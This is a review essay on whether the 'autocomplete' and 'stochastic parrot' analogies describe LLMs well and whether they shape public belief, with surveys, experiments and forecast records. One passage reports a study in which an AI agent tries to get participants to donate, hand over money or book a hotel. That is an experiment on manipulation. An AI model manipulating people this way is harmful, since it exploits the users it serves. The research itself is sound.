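The notes also show why a list of exact weights can be hard to interpret. An attention step calculates similarity using the product of two sets of weights. Doubling every number in one set and halving every number in the other leaves all the predictions unchanged, so two models can have different weights and use the same method.

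### Is the unknown part only data?

Guest and colleagues argue that networks and databases "exclusively house data". They compare a network to a digitised library that people search with a query language, and argue that the interesting part is the documents, not the query language. They also say that the change since the 1980s has been more data, from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million images in 2018 and nearly everything on the internet in 2025.

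Data on that scale was necessary, but it can't be the whole explanation. The lookup program that Liu and colleagues built could search trillions of tokens, yet it fell well short of ChatGPT. In a thread about *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* on an Italian mailing list, one reader made the related objection that searching billions of records takes a moment, while producing a large network's weights takes a vast number of calculations. The reader thought that large networks are understandable but not reproducible, because hardly anyone can repeat those calculations.

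Zakai answers the library comparison with a chess database that stores positions and who won from them. Suppose its developer secretly makes the program try every move two levels deep when a position isn't stored, then look up the resulting positions. Users now get useful answers for many new positions, but they can't tell whether an answer came from a record or from a search, or how deep the search went. We understand an ordinary query language because people designed it, but nobody designed the method by which a trained network turns its stored data into an answer.

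Compression raises the same problem, as Chiang's calculator example showed. A chess network might reduce each position to a count of the pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. It would then treat positions with the same pieces alike, including ones it had never seen. So its way of compressing the data is also its method for handling new positions. Zakai concludes that "data" and "algorithm" are two ways of describing the same unknown. Guest and colleagues accept that the compressed contents are unknown. If Zakai is right, they have unintentionally conceded that the algorithm is unknown too.

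### A dispute about a word, and some facts

Much of the disagreement is about the word "understand". Both sides agree that people know the code, the arithmetic and the training task, and that understanding a system doesn't require predicting its every output. Guest and colleagues call this knowledge understanding. Zakai treats understanding as a matter of degree and also wants to know why the mathematics leads to the model's behaviour, but doesn't think their definition is wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) records that Anthropic researchers made nearly the same distinction in 2023, when they said that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see.

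Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) separates networks that scientists use as models of the brain from networks that engineers use as statistical tools. An engineer may need to know only what task the network performs and how well, but a scientist comparing it with a brain has to know how it works inside.

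Researchers can also discover things about a network's method that don't follow from what they already know. Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude counts the characters on a line, which led them to expect that inserting "@@" would disrupt the count. Nobody could have predicted that from the architecture and the training task. Zakai has the better case on this point, and such results are hard to reconcile with the claim that networks only store data or provide correlations.

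The double pendulum is a poor parallel for a similar reason. Forecasts of its motion fail because nobody can measure its starting position exactly, whereas researchers can measure everything in an open network. The computer scientist David Bau told Persuasion that they can look at billions of neural signals within minutes, while a neuroscientist may spend five years on a handful of neurons. They can also run the model to see exactly what it does, but they lack an explanation of why.

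### Minds and consciousness

Neither argument settles whether an LLM has a mind. Zakai thinks some people reason that if nobody knows how networks work, the networks could be conscious. Zakai agrees with Guest and colleagues that this is a bad inference. People don't fully understand many things that nobody thinks are conscious. But a bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and Zakai doesn't claim to know whether this one does.

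The inference seems stronger on some theories of consciousness than on others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. If he was right, whether an LLM is conscious depends on its internal methods, and because we don't know what those are, the question remains open. Zakai mentions this view but is not convinced by it.

Knowing the mechanism does not rule out a mind either. Guest and colleagues refer to a gap described by the philosopher Leibniz, who argued that someone examining the physical parts of a thinking thing would find only parts, and no thoughts. They say that nobody can bridge this gap, even in principle, in engineered or biological systems. If even a perfect description of a brain would leave out its thoughts, the absence of thoughts from a description of a network is not evidence that the network has none.

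Whether people understand a model is a separate question from whether the model understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on how LLMs work internally makes it increasingly hard to maintain that they merely imitate language. They add that the findings support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Someone with a stricter theory could therefore reject the conclusion without disputing any of the experiments.

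Some explanations do make a system seem less like a mind. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, calls an explanation deflationary if it shows that something is simpler than it looked. Neuroskeptic's example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly repeated what people typed with small changes in wording. People who learned the trick had good reason to think less of the program. Other explanations, such as an account of how the heart works, don't make the thing they explain any less impressive. Logistic regression and kernel smoothing explain the components of an LLM, but they don't reveal a trick like ELIZA's that accounts for its answers.

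## Do these comparisons change what the public believes about AI?

Critics of "just autocomplete" worry that it leads people to underestimate AI, while critics of human-like language worry that it leads people to overestimate it. Both groups assume that a comparison can change what people believe. Testing this takes surveys to find out how people already picture AI, and experiments to see whether giving them a new picture changes their judgement. Researchers have tested many ways of describing AI, but there seems to be no published experiment on the words "autocomplete" or "parrot".

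### Tools, brains and search engines

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans for their own comparisons. They recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, matching the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like … because …". The researchers discarded some answers, including those that resembled ChatGPT's, which left nearly 11,800. Software then grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors.

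| Share of answers | Metaphors |
|---|---|
| 10% each | Tool, brain |
| 9% | Search engine |
| 7–8% each | Assistant, robot, computer |
| 5% each | Library, force that will shape the future |
| 3–4% each | Genie, mirror, child, synthesizer (something that combines ingredients), teacher |
| 1–2% each | Friend, lifeform, animal, unexplored realm, god, character from folklore |
| 0.5% | Thief |

Autocomplete and the parrot are not on the list. The nearest entry is probably the mirror, which includes answers about imitating people. One participant wrote that AI is "a computer predicting the next word" with no understanding, but such answers were too rare to form a separate group. The question was also about AI in general, and the researchers told people that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. The answers are therefore better evidence of what people associate with AI than of how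 they think an LLM works.

Cheng and colleagues scored every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it":

score = log [*P*(he or she) / *P*(it)]

In "AI is a teacher", a human pronoun fits better, so the score is above zero and the answer counts as human-like. If the two probabilities were 0.06 and 0.02, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1.

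To score each answer for warmth, the researchers used another model to turn it into a list of numbers. They did the same for words that people associate with warmth or coldness, then subtracted the average list for the cold words from the average for the warm ones. The result is a direction from cold to warm. An answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its list and that direction, so it lies between −1 and 1. They measured competence the same way.

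"A wise old friend" scored above zero on both warmth and competence. An uncle who is right half the time was rated warm but not competent, and a computer that looks up data by keyword was rated competent but cold. The answer about predicting the next word scored below zero on both, although that may be because it also mentioned having no understanding.

Over the period, the share of human-like answers rose by about a third and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, and those with a computer or search engine became less common. Average warmth was around 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the 41% rise was only a few hundredths of a point.

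These figures end in August 2024, and far more people have used chatbots since. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults used them by February 2026, roughly a quarter of them every day. More adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one, so the warmer metaphors of 2024 were not the start of general optimism about AI.

### How people think a chatbot answers

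A better guide to beliefs about the mechanism is a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the full data, people gave these answers when asked what an AI chatbot does when it responds:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
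| Guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

The second answer is close to the autocomplete comparison, and the analysis counts it as correct. With four options, random guessers would choose it 25% of the time, so the public did barely better than chance. Experience with chatbots made no difference. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database.

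The database answer is less wrong for chatbots that can search the web, as many can. A user who has watched one search has some reason to say that it looks things up. But the chatbot still writes its reply one token at a time, and the reply may differ from what the search found.

The poll also asked how AI learns to write. Only 39% said it had read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it. About half knew that "hallucination" means making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

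The analysis suggests that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust false answers too readily. This is plausible, but the poll did not test it. If it is true, "autocomplete" could help correct that belief among the 45% who hold it, even though the comparison leaves out most of what the weights do. Someone who already thinks of a chatbot as a phone keyboard would gain nothing from hearing it again. The effect of a comparison may therefore depend on what people already believe.

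People can also hold several pictures of AI at once. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, 39% of participants gave "just code" explanations when describing how much agency chatbots have. Yet in *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), a US survey, 49% of LLM users considered the models smarter than themselves. These beliefs don't contradict each other, since a person can think a calculator is only a machine and still trust it over their own arithmetic.

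Some people may say that a chatbot is "thinking" or "reading" because they have no other words for what it does, not because they have concluded that it has a mind. The research centre CNTI interviewed people in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, and found that they lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and fell back on words like these.

### Does the picture cause the trust?

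Cheng and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and previous use of AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. The full set of measures explained 18% of the variation in intention to use AI, up from 10%. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less than others did, and people who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more.

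Cheng and colleagues say that their data cannot show cause and effect. Friendlier metaphors may make people trust AI, but people who already trust it may also choose friendlier metaphors, and a good or bad experience with a chatbot could affect both their choice of metaphor and their trust.

The two measurements also partly overlap. Anyone who writes that AI is like a wise friend "because it knows a lot and can give very helpful advice" has already expressed trust. When the same person then gives AI a high trust rating, the researchers have partly measured one attitude twice. To find out whether a comparison changes people's judgement, researchers have to choose the comparison and assign it to participants at random.

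### The toddler and the executive

In one such experiment, conducted before ChatGPT's release, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a holiday by chatting with what they believed was an AI system (*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*). A person actually typed the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the system to each participant. Some descriptions compared the system to someone with low competence, such as a toddler, and others to someone with high competence, such as a shrewd executive.

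Psychologists had two competing theories about how the comparison would affect ratings. If people see what they expect to see, they should rate the system more highly when it is compared to an executive. If they notice the gap between what they expected and what they got, they should rate it more highly when it is compared to a toddler. The results for competence fitted the second theory. People who expected little competence found the system more usable and were more willing to use it again, although equally capable humans gave the replies in every case. The results for warmth fitted the first theory, and people who expected a warm system rated it more highly.

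In a further study, Khadpe and colleagues found that people preferred to try systems that sounded competent and warm. A modest description can therefore please a system's users but put off people who have not tried it. "Autocomplete" might have both effects, although it describes how something works, while "toddler" suggests a kind of character. The experiment also measured how much people liked the system, not how well they understood it.

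### Teaching people about next-word prediction

The closest test of the autocomplete idea is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Princeton University. Participants watched either no video or one of three short videos, which presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. In the machine video, a narrator explained that LLMs "simply predict what word comes next" and asked viewers how they would finish the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the". The narrator never mentioned autocomplete or parrots.

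In the first study, 470 people with little knowledge of AI rated how far LLMs possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video did not noticeably lower it. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since they already averaged 1.6 outside the companion group. But ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, averaged about 4.5, and hearing that LLMs simply predict words did not lower those either.

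People who watched the machine video felt more positive about LLMs in general than people who saw no video (4.98 points versus 4.48), even though its explanation makes LLMs sound less impressive. They were also more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted.

Nine months later, the researchers tested behaviour with 604 new participants. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But those who had watched the machine video agreed with the self-contradictory answers less often, 57% of the time compared with 62% across all groups. The difference is small and the study needs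 repeating, especially as real chatbots contradict themselves much less often than Theta did.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had people play the part of a model in training. Participants predicted tokens, imitated example answers and chose between responses, while a display showed their loss or reward changing. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with an AI agent that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel.

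Among the 274 participants, the odds that the agent succeeded were 42% lower for those who had played the model. If the agent had persuaded half of the control group, for instance, it would have persuaded about 37% of the other group. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the lesson seems to have changed what people did but not how much they said they trusted AI.

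Learning about prediction may not have caused this. The lesson also included examples of manipulation and showed how LLMs use emotional appeals, which may have made people more wary. Other lessons have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one lesson improved how students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

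### Human-like wording

Many researchers have warned that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), including Emily Bender, who co-wrote the parrot paper, tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two self-driving vehicles. In each pair, they described one product, chosen at random, in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, then asked people which they would trust more. Across 954 participants, human-like wording made no overall difference to trust.

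Some products were exceptions. In the first round, people chose the human-like version for themselves about 57% of the time when the researchers described recommendation systems as if they could think, and close to half the time when they described vehicles as acting independently. Human-like wording may also have effects that critics would not predict. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI when researchers presented it as having values.

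The most thorough test of wording is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). Between January and May 2026, they gave US participants seven or eight pages of articles to read and asked about their views before and after. Four groups read about either LLMs or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain language. For example, people given a human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the plain version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet on the catastrophic risks of AI. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

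The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing is effective, and whether AI is good for society. To measure the effect of the wording, Hou and colleagues compared how much views changed in the two versions:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

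They then calculated a Bayes factor for each result:

*BF* = *P*(data | there is an effect) / *P*(data | there is no effect)

Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times out of 10. The probability of this is 0.30 if the coin is weighted to give 80% heads and 0.044 if it is fair, so the Bayes factor in favour of the weighted coin is about 7. A factor well below 1 would be evidence that the coin is fair. An ordinary significance test can't provide such evidence, because it may miss an effect when the sample is too small. By convention, a Bayes factor of at least 3, or at most 1/3, counts as moderate evidence.

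Hou and colleagues had 13 measures of opinion, and hardly any of them responded to the wording.

| Result | Both technologies together | LLMs only | Recommendation systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of an effect | 0 | 1 (weak) | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Evidence of no meaningful effect | 12 | 7 | 10 |

The one exception concerned whether AI will become as good as human teachers. With so many measures, one weak result could easily be due to chance. The results can also depend on how large the researchers expect any effect to be, but they were much the same when the researchers assumed larger or smaller effects.

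Readers of the Doomsday packet became more negative about AI's impact on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). A single reading session can therefore shift some opinions, so the lack of an effect from wording was not simply due to people ignoring what they read.

The result for society is more convincing than the one for safety testing, because people answered the same question about society before and after reading. The questions about safety testing changed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the shift could come from the questions themselves. This problem cancels out when researchers compare people who read different versions of a text, but not when they measure one group's change over time. Even the Doomsday packet had no clear effect on whether people expected to lose control of AI.

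Participants also described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. Those who had read the Doomsday packet used more human-like language afterwards, though the evidence for this was modest (Bayes factor 2.7). Among people who read about LLMs, there was strong evidence that the human-like articles did not lead to more human-like descriptions than the plain ones.

### Why these results don't settle the question

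Calling an LLM "autocomplete" implies that it is simple and limited, whereas replacing "thinks" with "processes" may imply nothing about its abilities. Hou and colleagues' plain articles still described LLMs as remarkable and poorly understood. In the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected, human-likeness and competence were almost unrelated across individual answers, with a correlation of −0.07. For example, comparing AI to a library suggests more competence than comparing it to a thief, even though only the thief is human-like. Evidence about how human-like a description makes AI seem is therefore a poor guide to how competent it makes AI seem, and vice versa.

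A single session is also a poor guide because people may hear "it's just autocomplete" dozens of times over several years, from friends, teachers and journalists. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure could have effects that one reading does not, and that even a small effect could matter across a whole population. But experience can also weaken a description's influence. In the study with Theta, people who had seen the companion video rated LLMs' cognitive abilities lower if they had already used Theta's answers.

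### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the effect of these comparisons directly by giving participants the same short, accurate account of how an LLM works, with a different final sentence for each group. One group would read that an LLM is a kind of autocomplete, another that it is a stochastic parrot, and a third that it is like a brain. A fourth would get no comparison, and a fifth would read about something unrelated. Half of the people in the comparison groups would see the word "just", as in "just a kind of autocomplete", to separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of saying that an LLM is nothing more. Researchers could add groups to test proposed replacements for these analogies.

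Before reading, participants would say how they think a chatbot produces its answers. The researchers could then check whether "autocomplete" affects people who think the chatbot looks up answers in a database differently from people who already think it predicts words.

The main measure should be whether people's expectations become more accurate. Participants would estimate the chance that a particular model can do each of a list of tasks, such as repairing a program from an error message, adding two long numbers or explaining correctly how it did the sum. The researchers would have run the tasks beforehand and included some that the model fails. They could score each estimate with the Brier score:

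(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the person's estimate, and *o* is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model can do eight tasks out of ten. Someone who gives every task an 80% chance has an average score of 0.16. If hearing "just autocomplete" makes that person lower every estimate to 40%, the score worsens to 0.32. Another person might learn to expect particular failures and give the eight tasks a 90% chance and the other two 30%, for a score of 0.026. A survey of trust would show that the first person had become more sceptical, but not that they had become less accurate.

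Participants should also use the model on tasks where some of its answers are wrong, because people's behavior can change even when the trust they report does not. The researchers would need to repeat the messages over several weeks and test people again months later. They would also need roughly 400 people in each group to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, and about 1,600 in each to detect half that difference. Hou and colleagues had about 360 for each style of wording.

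## Have the analogies misled experts and institutions?

Experts who reason from ideas such as "autocomplete" or "parrot" sometimes make predictions that anyone can check. Bender and Koller, for instance, judged that "three plus five" was beyond any model trained only to predict text. A wrong prediction shows that an analogy misled an expert only if the expert gave the analogy, or the idea behind it, as the reason for the prediction.

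### Trophies and blocks

In 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, tested GPT-2 on questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Marcus considered GPT-2 a fair test of whether a system could master language just by training on a lot of it, and thought its failures proved that something more was necessary. Scott Alexander later put the same questions to an advanced version of GPT-3, adding a similar question each time in case OpenAI had taught the model Marcus's examples. The newer model had the same basic design as GPT-2 and got most of them right, so GPT-2's failures were weak evidence about the limits of that design.

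The computer scientist Kambhampati made a more careful argument about planning in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He described LLMs as "n-gram models on steroids" and GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3,001-gram model. He argued that LLMs piece together likely answers from what they have absorbed, and that nothing in their training or use suggests they can do principled reasoning.

His group had tested this with Blocks World, a puzzle in which a program must rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems, but its score collapsed when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with such changes. A system working from the rules should not need familiar names, so this was good evidence that GPT-4 was not doing so. In September 2024 the group reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best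 conventional LLM solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no conventional LLM solved even 5% of the disguised ones.

Results from newer models have overturned the general conclusion. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight domains. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

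| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best specialised planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Recognising familiar puzzles behind the random names explains little of Gemini's success. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the puzzles in four of the domains, including Blocks World. With the random names, it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains, the same drop as in the four it never recognised.

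Specialised planners still need far less computing power and are better in some domains. Kambhampati was also right about the models he tested, and his group treated reasoning models such as o1 as a separate class. But GPT-5 and Gemini are n-gram models in this broad sense too, so being one can't explain why earlier models failed. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably improved so much because OpenAI trained it specifically for reasoning.

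### Do small errors doom long answers?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, based a prediction on how LLMs produce text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites his argument under the title "Why autoregressive language models are exponentially diverging and doomed". "Autoregressive" means that each new token depends on the tokens already written. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of ruining the answer, the errors are independent, and the model can't correct them. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then

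*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens and only 0.004% for 1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar collapse only for a process that follows a single path without backtracking, branching or resetting. The paper also assumes, rather than derives, that uncertainty builds up at each step. Reasoning models can detect a mistake, write that it is wrong and try again.

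The formula is also very sensitive to *e*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. In the planning tests, GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. By this formula, a model would need 99.96% accuracy per step to have an even chance of doing so.

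Part of LeCun's worry was justified. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also found that models make more mistakes when their input contains their own earlier errors, though writing out their reasoning reduces this effect. Long tasks expose this weakness, but developers have still extended the length of the tasks LLMs can do.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that critics often confuse two explanations for why language models fail at planning. A model may be unable to go back while it writes, or it may have learned a poor method during training. The ability to backtrack would help with the first problem but might not fix the second.

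### A prediction that held up

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) also reasoned from the training task in *Embers of Autoregression*, but they predicted where models would do worse rather than what models could never do. They expected LLMs to be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where its likelihood should make no difference.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely ones. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12; a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online. When given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

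A formula from Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, helps to show how this can happen:

log odds of an answer = baseline preference + evidence in the prompt

Suppose the coded letters favour the correct sentence over a rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 100 times more common in ordinary text. The log odds of the correct sentence are then −4.6 + 3.0 = −1.6, so the model favours the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. The researchers use the formula to summarise a model's behaviour and don't assume the model calculates this way.

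The prediction held in a weaker form for o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. But o1 was nearly as good at some rare tasks as at common ones. It scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% at forming them from the first.

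In the 2026 study, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, yet each model's answers favored some shifts over others. Larger models may have weaker preferences, but the experiment did not test this.

Knowing that a model began as a text predictor can help experts guess which of two similar tasks it will do worse on, but has been a much worse guide to what later models can't do at all.

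### Do researchers think LLMs understand?

In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright recalls thinking in 1983 that people would have to deliberately build the connection between words and meaning into a machine. He notes that LLMs start training without anything like a dictionary and still learn to use language skillfully. His assumption about engineering was wrong, but people can accept this and still disagree about whether LLMs understand what they write.

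In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power, with 51% agreeing and 49% disagreeing. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports a survey of philosophers and computer scientists on a different question, whether LLMs can know things. Some of the answers were undecided or unclear.

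| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do LLMs know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers in fields including machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience. Only 29% considered current systems intelligent. The 16.2% who saw building intelligent systems as a research goal were more likely to consider current systems intelligent.

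These surveys can't show whether opinion has changed since 2022, because their questions used words with different meanings ("understand", "know" and "intelligent") and the researchers came from different fields. A "no" also can't be counted as an error, because it may depend on a definition that no test of ability can check.

### How far forecasts fell short

Forecasts of test scores and revenue are easier to check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

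| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
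| AI researchers: year in which AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, and it was about 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the advances in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

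Company leaders erred in the other direction. Todd writes that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. He calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, though the slowest developments took three times as long as expected.

### Other reasons for low forecasts

Todd's record is evidence against blaming the low forecasts on the idea that LLMs are just autocomplete. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level general AI by 2030, yet he still underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

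He gives more ordinary reasons. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in points as equal amounts of progress. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, three more doublings take it to 32%, but someone who expects it to keep rising by two points each time will predict only 10%. Another reason, closer to the sceptics' view, is that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

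Some forecasters did well. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software (forecast 88%, result 80.9%), and too pessimistic about Cybench, a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%). But people who expect dramatic progress can still underestimate its effects. The group expected three leading AI companies to reach only $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion.

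Others expected too much. The scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace they described. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

Forecasting is another example. The Forecasting Research Institute recounts that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen was right. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

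In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes that in 2025 he suspected LLMs were the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He based this doubt on what he had seen models do, not on the autocomplete analogy, and he dropped it when they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He has an interest in the success of AI forecasters because he works with a company that builds them, but competition results support him.

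A fair test would be to ask forecasters how they picture an LLM before they make predictions, then compare their errors. Todd's review shows how wrong people were, but it doesn't show which of them believed an analogy.

### Lin's six misconceptions

Institutions write their assumptions about AI into rules, which makes those assumptions easier to examine. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that phrases such as "stochastic parrot" began as limited arguments and turned into folk theories, or informal explanations, when people applied them to whole systems. Kelsey Piper had made a similar complaint about journalists. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, asks people to keep four distinctions in mind:

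- **Training task and deployed system.** A system that connected an OpenAI model to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.
- **Learned probabilities and a particular answer.** The same weights can produce a dull or a surprising reply, depending on the instructions and the temperature setting.
- **Three kinds of memory.** Information may be in the weights, in the current conversation or in storage outside the model.
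- **Competence and agency.** A system can do a task well without having beliefs or desires.

Lin uses these distinctions to explain six misconceptions, two of which pair opposite mistakes.

| Misconception | What is true | What people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete or parrots | Base models learn to predict the next token | They ignore later training and tools |
| LLMs are the average of the internet | Pretraining favours common patterns | They think bland output is inevitable |
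| LLMs only memorise their training text | Models repeat some passages word for word | They treat all output as copied |
| LLMs remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may store conversations | They misjudge what the product keeps |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | They forget that fine-tuning changes the weights |
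| LLMs think like people, or understand nothing | Models can do many tasks without a human-like mind | They credit models with beliefs, or dismiss their abilities |

Lin also cites two medical trials to show that a model's abilities depend on how people use it. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, then the AI combined the two assessments. These doctors scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

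### One sentence in a journal policy

Lin applies the scheme to the AI policies of the publisher SAGE and two psychology associations. The Association for Psychological Science, for example, warns that LLMs "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible".

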